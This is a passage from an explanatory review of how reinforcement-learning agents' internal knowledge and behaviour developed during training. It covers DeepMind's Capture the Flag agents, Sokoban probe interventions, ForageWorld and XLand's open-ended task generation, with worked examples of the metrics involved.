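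Like the probes, the map indicates that the internal state differs between these situations, but it is weaker evidence. Successive internal states are nearly identical, so any stretch of play in one room with one flag status will tend to form a clump, whatever the network encodes. t-SNE also preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them have little meaning. A stricter version of the map would use only one moment from each game.

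The saliency maps show what drives a neuron by charting its sensitivity to each pixel. For example, the sensitivity of the neuron for whether an opponent is holding a flag moved from the flag carrier to both opponents, and then to the on-screen display once the flag was home.

The shift suggests that the neuron combines several sources of evidence rather than detecting one shape or colour. But this is one neuron in one situation, and because the display shows flag status, a neuron that represents a fact about a flag may need little memory or inference. This could be true even of the teammate neuron. In a two-against-two game, if the opposing flag is being carried and the agent does not have it, the teammate must. If the display distinguishes a carried flag from a dropped one, the network only has to combine that with whether the agent is the carrier.

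### Whether a selective neuron matters to play

Saliency maps show how the picture affects a neuron, but not how the neuron's activity affects the agent's actions. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents' compressed representation of the game "enabled them to execute complex behavioural motifs". This is a causal claim, but the 2018 preprint reports no experiment that removed or altered any of these neurons.

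The researchers did run this type of experiment on tagging, randomly cancelling some of the trained agent's tags and measuring how often it still beat a Bot 3 team. Cutting the agent's tagging accuracy from 80% to 40% lowered its chance of winning from 100% to 90%. Fixing the flag neuron at a constant value and replaying the same games would have measured the neuron's importance in a comparable way.

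There was already a reason at DeepMind to doubt that selective neurons matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the assumption in networks that classify images. Two of the paper's four authors, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, also worked on Capture the Flag. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

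where μ*max* is the unit's average activity for the class of image that excites it most and μ*−max* is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for pictures of cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time (in the larger networks, one group of units that apply the same filter across the image) and measured how much the network's errors on new images increased.

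In three image-classification networks, removing the more selective units tended to do no more damage than removing others. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. A different measure, which also gives credit to units with some information about several classes, produced similar results.

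Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same structure on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images were less affected by removing units than the five that did worst. This suggests that concentrating a fact in one neuron is not a sign of a better network.

They also discuss a finding that networks with more concept-selective units were better at recognising actions, which seems to point the other way. They reply that those networks differed in size, and a bigger network may have more selective units because it has more units overall. The same objection applies to comparing the four neurons in the FTW agent with the two in the self-play agent. The FTW agent has a second recurrent network, so the decision tree may have had more units to choose from.

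These results may not apply to the Capture the Flag agent. Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity for classes, which are the answers their networks were trained to give, and note that selectivity for features might work differently. "My teammate has the flag" is a feature, since the agent's outputs are actions. The networks Morcos and colleagues studied also process each image once, from input to output. In a recurrent network like the agent's, a unit's activity at one step affects all later steps, so removing a unit that stores a fact could do damage that builds up over seconds.

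The choice of replacement value would matter too. In the image classifiers, fixing units at their average activity did more harm than setting them to zero. An LSTM unit's output can be positive or negative, so zero does not mean the unit is off, and might even be its usual output when the teammate has the flag.

Even carefully removing the neuron might have no effect, because the fact could be decoded from many units before the neuron became selective. If those units still carried the fact, the rest of the network could go on using it. An unchanged win rate would then show that the agent can win as often without this neuron, but not whether it uses the fact. To test that, an experimenter would have to remove every trace of the fact that a probe can find.

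The FTW agent's structure allows an easier first check if the neuron is in the fast network. That network affects the current action only through the numbers *z*, whose mean is a linear function of its units' activity. The neuron's weights in that function show how far it moves *z*. Weights near zero would mean that the neuron affects play only through its influence on later steps, if at all.

### Changing the internal state of a Sokoban agent

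Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment missing from the Capture the Flag research in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A bad push can make a level impossible, so planning ahead helps. Like the FTW agent, this agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for simulating the results of its actions. It has three recurrent layers and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

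The researchers fitted linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the main probes take only that square's 32 numbers as input.

Most squares never see another box, which creates the same problem as DeepMind's 97% threshold. Bush and colleagues dealt with it by using the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers of one kind that are right (precision) with the share of real cases that it finds (recall):

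$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each probe's score is the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the five answers. On the box question, a comparison probe given only the contents of the square found 99.8% of the "never" squares, but none of the squares where the answer was up, down or left. It averaged about 0.25, compared with about 0.93 for a probe on the agent's second layer. So the network holds information about future pushes that is not visible in the square.

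To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers changed it. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tested five random patterns of similar size. Each figure is an average over 200 levels and five separately fitted probes or, for the comparison, the five random patterns.

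| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe pattern | Agent's own route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's own route are strong in every layer, but those for the box are weaker, particularly in the first layer. Random patterns sometimes worked as well, though their success varied from one pattern to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the short route.

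A further experiment answers part of this objection. The researchers built 200 levels that the agent always fails if it has to move immediately, because it blocks a corridor with the nearest box. It solves most of them if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Adding the right patterns let the agent solve levels of this kind without the delay. Random damage to a network seldom makes it better at a puzzle, so this is good evidence that the agent acts on the information.

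Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through training, saving a copy after every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million. They fitted new probes to each copy, using games that copy had played. Most of the information about future moves and pushes appeared early in this period, though the probes' F1 scores after 50 million moves were still somewhat below those for the finished agent. Copies with higher F1 scores also gained more from five steps of standing still, measured by how many extra levels they solved out of 1,000.

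This is the closest parallel to the question of whether knowledge comes before behaviour, and here the two emerged together. The researchers infer that the agent gains reliably from extra time only once its representations are formed well enough. But any two abilities that improve with training will be correlated across 50 copies of one agent, and the correlation does not show which came first. The route-changing experiments used the finished agent. Repeating them on the early copies would show when the agent began to act on the information, not just when the information became decodable.

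The same method could work in Capture the Flag. An experimenter could add the probe's pattern for "my teammate has the flag" while the teammate does not have it, and check whether the agent starts to follow or protect its teammate. Doing this after 45,000 and 200,000 training games would test whether the spread-out version of the fact already affected play. It would be harder than in Sokoban, where the researchers knew where to make each change because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board, which the FTW agent's recurrent networks lack.

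### Combining neural and behavioural records

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) took a different approach that borrows from the study of animals. Their agent lives in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out where the agent has eaten and returns slowly, so the agent has to remember several places. Each life takes place in a new arena.

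The researchers used a linear method to predict the agent's past and future positions from the state of its 512-unit recurrent network at one moment. The predictions were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. The researchers interpret this as memory and planning. Some of the success on future positions may come from the agent's slowness, since trained agents slept in about 26% of steps and cannot move while asleep. The chance level was based on the agent's average displacement per step, which may not fully correct for this effect.

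The researchers modelled which food patch the agent chose to revisit, treating each decision as made 50 steps before the agent ate. The agent favoured patches that it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, its food, and avoided those where it had met more predators. This supports the claim about memory, because a preference based on past visits requires some record of them. In a later account with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) hope to add other agents to ForageWorld, both competitors and partners, which would bring this work closer to Capture the Flag.

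Simmons-Edler and colleagues also switched off a side task that required their agent to output its position relative to where it started. DeepMind did not report doing this kind of test with the FTW agent. Without the task, the researchers could no longer decode the agent's position better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The researchers describe the agent's planning as emerging from the network's own dynamics, but their evidence relies on the agent's knowledge of position, which depended on explicit training. The FTW agent's side tasks were less closely related to the facts that DeepMind probed, so this result is only indirect evidence about where the FTW agent's knowledge came from.

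Behaviour in ForageWorld changed abruptly during training. Early on, the agent mostly stayed near its starting point and waited. At around 20,000 rounds of training, it began to travel much further, balance food against water, and make tools far more often. Its defence against predators also began to improve, but more slowly. The agent's position could be decoded more accurately as training went on, but the researchers do not say whether this improvement came before or after the shift in behaviour. They also did not alter the network's state during play, so timing is the only evidence that connects the improved decoding to the change in behaviour.

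## How Capture the Flag behaviour changed over 450,000 games

Jaderberg and colleagues tracked the FTW agents' tactics through training without choosing in advance which ones to look for. They cut recorded games into two-second segments and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 clusters, an approach inspired by models of mouse behaviour. They then named clusters that resembled familiar tactics, such as "teammate following" and "home base defence".

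### Finding behaviours without labels

A two-second stretch contains 30 agent steps. The game engine describes each step with 56 yes-or-no features, all from one player's point of view.

| What the features describe | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the other three players is within a set distance | 3 |
| Whether each base and each flag is within a set distance | 4 |
| Flag captures, drops, pick-ups and returns by the agent, its teammate or an opponent | 12 |
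| Tags by the agent or against it | 4 |
| The type of room the agent is in | 4 |
| Which players the agent can see | 5 |
| Which players are in the same room | 5 |
| Whether the bases are visible | 4 |
| Where the flags are, who holds them and whether they are visible | 13 |
| Whether the agent is respawning | 2 |

A stretch therefore consists of 30 × 56 = 1,680 values, most of which repeat from one step to the next. The researchers compressed them with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns the stretch *x* into a code *v* of 128 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the stretch from the code. Training maximises

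$$\mathbb{E}_{q(v|x)}[\log p(x|v)] - D_{KL}[\,q(v|x)\,\|\,p(v)\,]$$

where *q* is the encoder's probability distribution over codes, *p*(*x*|*v*) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true stretch, and *p*(*v*) is a fixed bell curve. The penalty stops the codes from drifting far apart, so similar stretches tend to receive similar codes.

The researchers then fitted 32 Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the codes of 400,000 data points and grouped the stretches into clusters by which distribution was most likely to have produced each code. They chose the number 32. Fewer clusters might have combined two tactics, and more might have split one tactic into several. They pooled all the agents' games into one data set, so a cluster means the same thing for early and late copies of the agent.

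Each agent played 1,000 games for this analysis, which gave 150,000 stretches of play, each from one player's point of view. Jaderberg and colleagues call the shares of these stretches in each cluster, taken together, a behavioural fingerprint.

The features cover situations and events but leave out the agent's actions. If the agent and a flag-carrying teammate both happen to be running home along the same corridor, the stretch could well land in the "teammate following" cluster. How often a behaviour occurs also depends on how often the agent gets the chance:

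$$P(\text{following}) = P(\text{teammate has the flag}) \times P(\text{agent follows} \mid \text{teammate has the flag})$$

Suppose that early in training the teammate has the flag 5% of the time and the agent follows the teammate in 40% of those moments, so following takes up 2% of play. If the teammate learns to carry the flag 15% of the time, following rises to 6% of play, even though the agent still follows in 40% of those moments. The paper charts how often each behaviour cluster occurs, but does not separate how often the agent has the chance to follow from how often it does so when it can.

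### What a fixed opponent controls for

In every game recorded for the fingerprints, two copies of the agent played against two copies of Bot 3. Bot 3 doesn't learn, so a change in the fingerprint can't be due to opponents improving. In the training games, opponents improved along with the agent, so more home-base defence might only have meant that opponents were attacking better.

However, the teammate also changed, because it was a copy of the agent under study. If the agent follows its teammate less at 300,000 games than at 200,000, its own preferences may have changed, or the teammate may now move differently and be harder to keep up with. Pairing every saved copy of the agent with the same teammate would have distinguished between these explanations.

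Bot 3 also has limited ability. It can read the whole map and game state, but its attacking and aiming settings are at half their maximum, and the trained FTW agents won essentially all their games against it. Agents that win this easily have little need to defend, so the fingerprints may understate how much the late agents defended against one another. They could also miss tactics that only appear against a strong team.

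### Camping, following and defending

Jaderberg and colleagues chart three of the 32 clusters through training. One of them, "opponent base camping", appeared early. A camping agent waits in the opposing base for the flag to reappear, for instance after its teammate has scored with it, and can then take it again at once. Among the agents studied, only FTW agents with both the slow and the fast network camped. The version without the slow network also trained in a population with evolving rewards, so camping seems to depend on the two-speed design, which favours actions that stay consistent over a second or more.

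"Teammate following" became very common around the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) attribute the decline to agents learning "to cooperate in a more complementary manner". A player who goes ahead to the opposing base instead of following a teammate can collect the next flag. A shortage of opportunities to follow is an unlikely cause, because the finished agents captured many flags per game, and each capture gives the scorer's teammate a carrier to follow.

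The two-player *fetch* test gives this explanation some support. In it, two copies of an agent play Capture the Flag without opponents on unfamiliar indoor maps, and the score is the number of flags they bring home. Over 10,000 matches, pairs of full FTW agents averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for FTW agents without the slow network, 14 for the scripted bots and 9 for the self-play agent. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the higher score to a coordination strategy that the weaker versions lacked. But faster navigation by each player could also raise the score, and testing one player alone would have shown how much of the gain came from teamwork. The test also used only fully trained agents, so it can't show whether this coordination developed as following declined.

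"Home base defence" increased towards the end of training. Jaderberg and colleagues write that it "resurges", so it must also have been more common at some earlier point. The early version may have been simpler. Players start in their own base, and a beginner who rarely finds the way out would often stand near its own flag. The algorithm might group some of this with deliberate defence.

This chart's caption divides training into three phases but does not name them or give the number of games at which each begins. The phases are a way of presenting the curves and do not come from a statistical test for sudden changes.

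### When the agents played most like humans

The researchers also computed a fingerprint for human players and compared it with the agents' using the Hellinger distance. For two fingerprints with shares *p* and *q* in each cluster *k*, this is

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{32}\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for fingerprints with no cluster in common. Suppose there are only three clusters, and humans spend 20% of their time following, 10% camping and 70% on everything else. An agent that splits its time 15%, 15% and 70% is at a distance of 0.07 from the humans, and one that splits it 2%, 30% and 68% is at 0.27.

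The FTW agent played most like humans after 200,000 games. By then it had already passed the rating of strong human players, and with further training it grew stronger and less like them. It may have discovered human tactics and then moved beyond them.

But part of the similarity could reflect equal skill. The features record who holds each flag and whether the agent is respawning, which depend heavily on how well a team is doing, so two equally strong teams could have similar fingerprints while using different tactics. Comparing only moments in the same situation, such as just after the teammate picks up the flag, would reduce this problem. Jaderberg and colleagues also don't specify which human games they used. Each participant played only two games against Bot 3, and their other opponents were people or agents, which would also alter the fingerprint.

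### Changes in the internal reward

While the agents' behaviour was changing, the reward for picking up flags fell, and the reward for tagging and the penalty for opposing captures doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues chart the "relative" size of these reward weights but don't define the term. If it means a weight's share of the total, the shares for tagging and opposing captures could double without any change in those two weights. Suppose picking up a flag has a weight of 8, tagging and opposing captures have a weight of 1 each, and the other ten events add up to 2. The total is 12, so tagging has a share of about 8%. If the pick-up weight falls to 2, the total becomes 6 and tagging's share rises to about 17%. The agent's incentives would still change, because its choice between two courses of action depends on how their rewards compare.

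There was a limit to how fast the table could change. A weight that moves in steps of 20% needs four upward steps to double. If each weight has a 5% chance of changing when an agent copies another, four changes take 80 copies on average, or at least 80,000 games with at most one copy every 1,000 games. Selection can speed this up by favouring the lines of agents in which useful changes happened sooner. The population could also change faster early in training by copying agents that had started with useful values, because the 30 agents started with random tables in which the same weight could differ by a factor of up to 100.

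Jaderberg and colleagues note that the late rise in home-base defence is "in line with" the larger penalty for opposing captures. A causal link is plausible but hard to establish, because agents copy networks and reward tables together. A network that defends well for reasons unrelated to its reward table could win often, and other agents would then copy its table too. Stronger opponents in the training games could also have made both defending and a larger penalty more useful.

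The self-play agent trained on the standard *Quake III* points, which include no penalty for opposing captures. If it defended its base as often as the late FTW agent, the penalty is very unlikely to be essential for base defence. Jaderberg and colleagues chart the self-play agent's behaviour but do not discuss it as evidence about the penalty. A more direct test would be to train one population with a fixed reward table and another with an evolving one, keeping everything else the same.

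### Changes in what the agent recalls

The FTW agent's external memory is another record, because the researchers know where on the map the agent was each time it wrote to it. They found the ten memories the agent read most often and mapped where it had written them. An agent that spends half the game in one corridor would read many memories from that corridor even if it chose at random, so the researchers compared the FTW agent's reads with random reads from places it had already visited.

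The locations the agent preferred to recall changed considerably over training. By 450,000 games, across 1,000 generated maps, it read more often than chance from memories formed near its own base and just outside the opposing one. In one example game, it mostly recalled its own recent path while exploring a new map. Later in the game, in almost the same situation, it instead recalled entering the opposing base.

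Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that recalling the entrances helps the agent find its way on unfamiliar maps. The evidence that the agent uses this information is somewhat better than a probe would provide, because the agent's own network reads from the memory during play. But the maps of these memories show only where the agent wrote them, not what they contain or how they affect its next action. Researchers could test the suggestion by blocking reads of memories written at the entrances and measuring how long the agent then takes to reach the flag.

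### Skill against human players

The researchers measured the agents' skill by having saved copies of them play evaluation games with other agents and scripted bots. For comparison, they used 40 people with experience of first-person games, who played in five tournaments of eight people each. After two games against Bot 3, each person played seven games with teammates and opponents that the organisers drew at random from humans, FTW agents and FTW agents without the slow network. The participants did not know which players were which and could not communicate. The maps were new to everyone.

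Humans beat a team of two FTW agents only when paired with an agent, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

The points at which the agents overtook humans are less certain than the final result. To get usable ratings from so few games, the researchers pooled the best 20% of participants as "strong" and the other 80% as "average". The strong group had eight people, who took part in at most 56 of the mixed games. Picking the best performers also tends to pick those who were lucky. If the researchers used the same games to choose the strong group and to rate it, the group's rating is too high and the agents passed it before 180,000 games. The researchers also do not say whether people played against copies of the agent from that stage of training. If people played only the finished agents, the crossing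 points rely on Elo ratings to compare players who never met, and those comparisons can be wrong when one team's style works especially well against another's.

An agent's rating can also rise because its aim improves, so a higher rating doesn't directly measure better tactics. The trained agents hit with 80% of their tag attempts, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. Cancelling some of the agents' tags, so that successful ones came later, did not affect their chance of beating a Bot 3 team as long as the average time to a successful tag was at most 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, their chance of winning fell to 85%.

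For the 2019 account, DeepMind trained new agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of games against them and average players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged about as often as humans but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Quick reactions are therefore not the main reason for the agents' advantage, but this result is from finished agents, so it is not evidence of what raised the rating at each stage.

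Two professional games testers had more success. They played as a team, and could talk to each other, against a fixed pair of FTW agents on a single complex map. After six hours they could win consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents were no longer learning and kept using routes that people could predict, a weakness the rating curve does not show.

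### The combined timeline

The table combines the records of knowledge, rewards, behaviour and skill. Where the researchers describe a change without giving a number of games, its place in the table is approximate, and the changes in neighbouring rows may have happened in a different order.

| Games played | Type of record | Change | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Knowledge | Own base, opposing base and flag pick-up become decodable, in that order | Order stated, no number |
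| Early | Reward | Picking up the opposing flag has a large weight | Described, no number |
| Early | Behaviour | Camping in the opposing base appears | Described, no number |
| 45,000 | Knowledge | "My teammate has the flag" is decodable from many neurons | Stated |
| About 100,000 | Skill | Agents pass the average human's rating | Read from a chart |
| About 180,000 | Skill | Agents pass the strong humans' rating | Read from a chart |
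| About 200,000 | Knowledge | A single neuron represents "my teammate has the flag" | Stated |
| 200,000 | Behaviour | Human play is most similar to the agent's | Stated |
| Midway (half of training is 225,000) | Behaviour | Teammate following is very common, then mostly disappears | Described, no number |
| Later | Reward | The pick-up weight falls, and the weights on tagging and opposing captures double | Described, no number |
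| Towards the end | Behaviour | Home-base defence increases again | Described, no number |
| 450,000 | Memory | Recall centres on the area near the agent's own base and just outside the opposing one | Stated |

The game counts are also approximate, because the researchers examined only saved copies of the agent. A fact first found to be decodable at 45,000 games became decodable sometime between the previous copy they examined and that one. Likewise, "most similar at 200,000 games" means most similar among the copies they compared.

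### Whether knowledge came before behaviour

If knowledge comes first, a fact should become decodable before the behaviours that depend on it appear. This record allows only one close comparison, between knowing whether the teammate has the flag and following a teammate who has it. The fact was decodable by 45,000 games, and Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents "discovered and discarded" following midway through training. If midway means roughly 225,000 games, the fact was decodable up to 180,000 games before the behaviour appeared.

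The size of this lead is uncertain because a probe can detect a fact as soon as the internal state carries a weak trace of it, while the date for following marks when it was very common. Suppose that following took up 0.5% of play at 30,000 games, 3% at 100,000 and 8% at 225,000. On a chart it would appear to emerge midway through training, even though it had begun before the fact was known to be decodable. A fairer comparison would date the knowledge and the behaviour by the same rule, such as when each first reached half its highest value.

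Even if the fact did come first, a long delay would not show that the agent was waiting to learn something. To follow a flag carrier, an agent needs a teammate who regularly takes the flag, and it must keep up through unfamiliar corridors. These skills were still improving after 45,000 games, when the agents were rated below an average human.

It is unclear whether the single neuron explains the following behaviour better. The neuron appeared at around 200,000 games, close to the period when following was common, so the agent may have started to follow its teammate once it had a clear signal that the teammate had the flag. But the dates are too approximate to show which came first, and nobody tested whether the neuron affected the agent's movements.

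The order is even less clear for camping. The agent learned to recognise the opposing base and started camping there early in training, but the researchers give no number of games for either. Camping could also have helped the agent learn to recognise the base, since an agent that spends more time there gets more practice.

There was probably a long gap between the agent learning about its home base and defending it. The base was among the first things it learned about, but defence became prominent only towards the end of training. Changing rewards could explain this gap without any change in knowledge. For example, if over the next few seconds an agent could either attack, with a 60% chance of picking up the flag, or stay at home, with a 30% chance of preventing an opposing capture, the better choice would depend on the reward for each outcome.

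| Stage | Pick-up reward | Penalty for opposing capture | Value of attacking | Value of defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Late | 1 | 4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |

These hypothetical weights move in the same directions as the real ones. The agent should attack early in training and defend late, although it knows the same things about the game at both stages. Population-based training also adjusted the learning rate and the timing of the slow network, as well as the reward weights. Because all these changes happened during one run, we cannot tell from the order of events whether new knowledge caused any particular behaviour.

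However, the changing rewards do not fully explain why agents mostly stopped following their teammates. A higher reward for tagging should, if anything, encourage agents to stay near a teammate carrying the flag, because opponents will try to reach the carrier. Better coordination between teammates, which Jaderberg and colleagues propose, seems a more likely reason.

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) studied a team of agents that played the video game *Dota 2*. It used a model trained on the agents' internal states to look for plans, and found evidence that the agents planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out. This delay occurs within a single game, so it doesn't show the order in which agents acquire abilities over training. An agent could learn to plan and to carry out its plans at the same stage of training, and still form each plan well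 before acting on it.

The decline of following also shows why behaviour is an unreliable guide to what an agent no longer knows. Jaderberg and colleagues present a neuron selective for "my teammate has the flag" as one result of training. That fact should have become harder to decode if the agent had stopped following because it had lost track of who held the flag. The agent may instead have started using the fact to decide when to wait at the opposing base, since the flag will soon reappear there when a teammate is about to score.

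A direct test would start every saved copy of the agent in the same situations, such as the moment a fixed teammate picks up the flag. The experimenter could record what a probe decodes from the agent's internal state and where the agent goes next. Because every copy would have the same teammate and the same opportunities to follow it, a change in following would reflect a change in the agent.

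## XLand: how competence grew over five generations

The Capture the Flag agents played one game throughout their training, while their rewards and opponents changed. In XLand, the game changed too. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes how DeepMind trained five populations of agents, one after another, and kept replacing their tasks as they improved. The researchers tracked performance throughout training but analysed an agent's internal state only after it was trained. Their results can therefore show how competence grew, but not whether the agents gained knowledge of the games before they became competent at them.

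### Worlds and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting state of a simulated 3D space, with a landscape of ramps and flat tiles at up to six heights, movable objects in three colours and four shapes, and starting positions for the players. A program generates the worlds, and a 9-by-9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

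The game gives each player a goal, built from four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to particular players, objects and floors, these produce 212 basic facts, such as "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal joins facts, or their opposites, with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". Here is an example with two options:

$$g = [\text{hold(me, purple sphere)} \wedge \text{near(me, yellow pyramid)}] \vee \text{on(black cube, blue floor)}$$

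The player can hold the purple sphere while standing within a metre of the yellow pyramid, or get the black cube onto the blue floor. If *h*, *n* and *o* are 1 when the three facts are true and 0 when they are false, the reward at each step is

$$r = \max(\min(h, n),\, o)$$

A player who holds the sphere far from the pyramid gets max(min(1, 0), 0) = 0. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the highest possible score is 900.

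The agent receives a colour picture of 72 by 96 pixels, some information about its movement and any object it is holding, and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. Unlike the FTW agent, it does not receive its last reward when choosing actions, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has reached its goal.

### Participation and normalised scores

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks. A player who starts beside the right object can score almost 900, while the best possible player might score 100 against an opponent who keeps taking the object away. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score by the best score they know to be achievable:

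$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\min_{\text{co-players}} \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agent}}]}{\max_{\text{mixture}}\, \min_{\text{co-players}} \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{mixture}}]}$$

*R* is the score, and the minimum means the score is taken against the co-players and co-player goals that make the task hardest. A mixture picks one of the known agents at random with fixed probabilities, as a good rock-paper-scissors player picks among the three moves.

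The table shows how this works for an imaginary agent with five tasks.

| Task | Agent's score | Best known mixture's score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| C | 360 | 600 | 60% |
| D | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| E | 840 | 700 | 120% |

The agent's participation is 80%, because it gets some reward in four of the five tasks. Its 50th percentile is its score on the middle task, 60%. Its 10th percentile falls between its scores on the two worst tasks, at 8% by linear interpolation. With thousands of tasks, a 10th percentile of 23% means that the agent scored below 23% on about a tenth of them. An average of the raw scores would hide the failure on task A, because task E alone supplies 63% of the total.

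An agent that brushes past the right cube for one step, less than a seventh of a second, counts as participating in a task, and so does one that stays beside it for two minutes. The 10th percentile better measures whether an agent is reliable across many kinds of task.

The agent scored above 100% on task E because it beat the best mixture, which would be impossible if the mixture could include the agent itself. During training, DeepMind added the best agent of each generation to the set of known agents, so the standard rose. If a later agent raised the best score from 300 to 400, an agent that scored 300 would fall from 100% to 75%.

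For the published results, DeepMind instead used a fixed set of seven co-players from earlier in the project, including one that never moves and one that acts at random. The best score achieved by any mixture of these older agents counted as 100%, so later agents could score above 100%. Results from different generations are comparable because the set stayed the same. However, an agent that scores 100% can be far from perfect play. If the older agents' best score was 200 out of a possible 900, an agent at 112% scored only 224.

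The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with all seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks. DeepMind excluded these worlds and games from training, along with copies of the games that differed only in the colours of objects.

### Three nested processes

The innermost process is reinforcement learning, which updates an agent's network every few seconds. The network has a recurrent part and a goal-attention module, which Stooke and colleagues call GOAT. The module estimates future reward for the whole goal and for each option, and shifts towards an option with a higher estimate than the whole goal. DeepMind also trained the network to predict whether each relation in its goal is currently true. The XLand agents were therefore trained directly to recognise some facts about the game, while the FTW agents were not.

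The second process works over hours and selects the tasks. A program proposes a task, and the agent and a player that acts at random each try it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

- the agent does not already score highly too often
- the agent beats the random player by some margin often enough
- the random player's average score is low

In Stooke and colleagues' example settings, the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the random player by more than 2 in all ten attempts, while the random player must average less than 5. The tasks and scores below are hypothetical.

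| Proposed task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand near a cube that is in view | 700 to 800 | 3 | Rejected, too easy |
| Bring a sphere down from a higher floor | 60 to 300 | 0 | Accepted |
| Make the opponent hold a pyramid | 0 | 0 | Rejected, too hard |
| Be near any of three common objects | 200 to 400 | 40 | Rejected, luck is enough |

The settings at the start of training were looser. The agent had to beat the random player by more than 7.5, which is one second of reward, in at least one of its ten attempts. A task counted as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 every time. As written, the rule also required the random player's average score to be below 0. Scores cannot be negative, so the program presumably accepted tasks on which the random player scored nothing.

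Population-based training adjusted each agent's individual settings along with its learning rate. In the later generations, one agent could replace another only if it scored at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and more than 1% higher on the sum of the three. The replacement also took over the better agent's current set of training tasks.

The third process takes days and links the generations. Each new population starts with fresh networks. For its first four billion steps, a second training objective penalises differences between the new agent's choice of actions and that of the previous generation's best agent:

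$$\ell_t = (1 - r_{t-1})\, D_{KL}[\,\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t \,\|\, \pi_t\,]$$

Here π is the probability distribution over actions. The factor in front is 0 whenever the agent's goal was satisfied at the previous step, so a new agent imitates how its teacher reaches the goal but not what the teacher does once there. The teacher also joins the pool of co-players for later generations.

XLand agents trained on much more experience than the Capture the Flag agents. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At 7.5 steps per second, that is about 845 years of play, compared with four years for an FTW agent.

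### From some reward to high scores

In the first two generations, DeepMind did not reward agents for keeping their goals satisfied. It used a method called self reward-play, which rewards an agent whenever its goal switches from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

The agent's estimate of future reward resets after each switch, so it learns to make the next switch as quickly as possible. If the goal is to have a sphere near a pyramid, the agent has to bring them together, separate them, and bring them together again. This is meant to encourage exploration. With the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around risks undoing a satisfied goal that it has not recognised.

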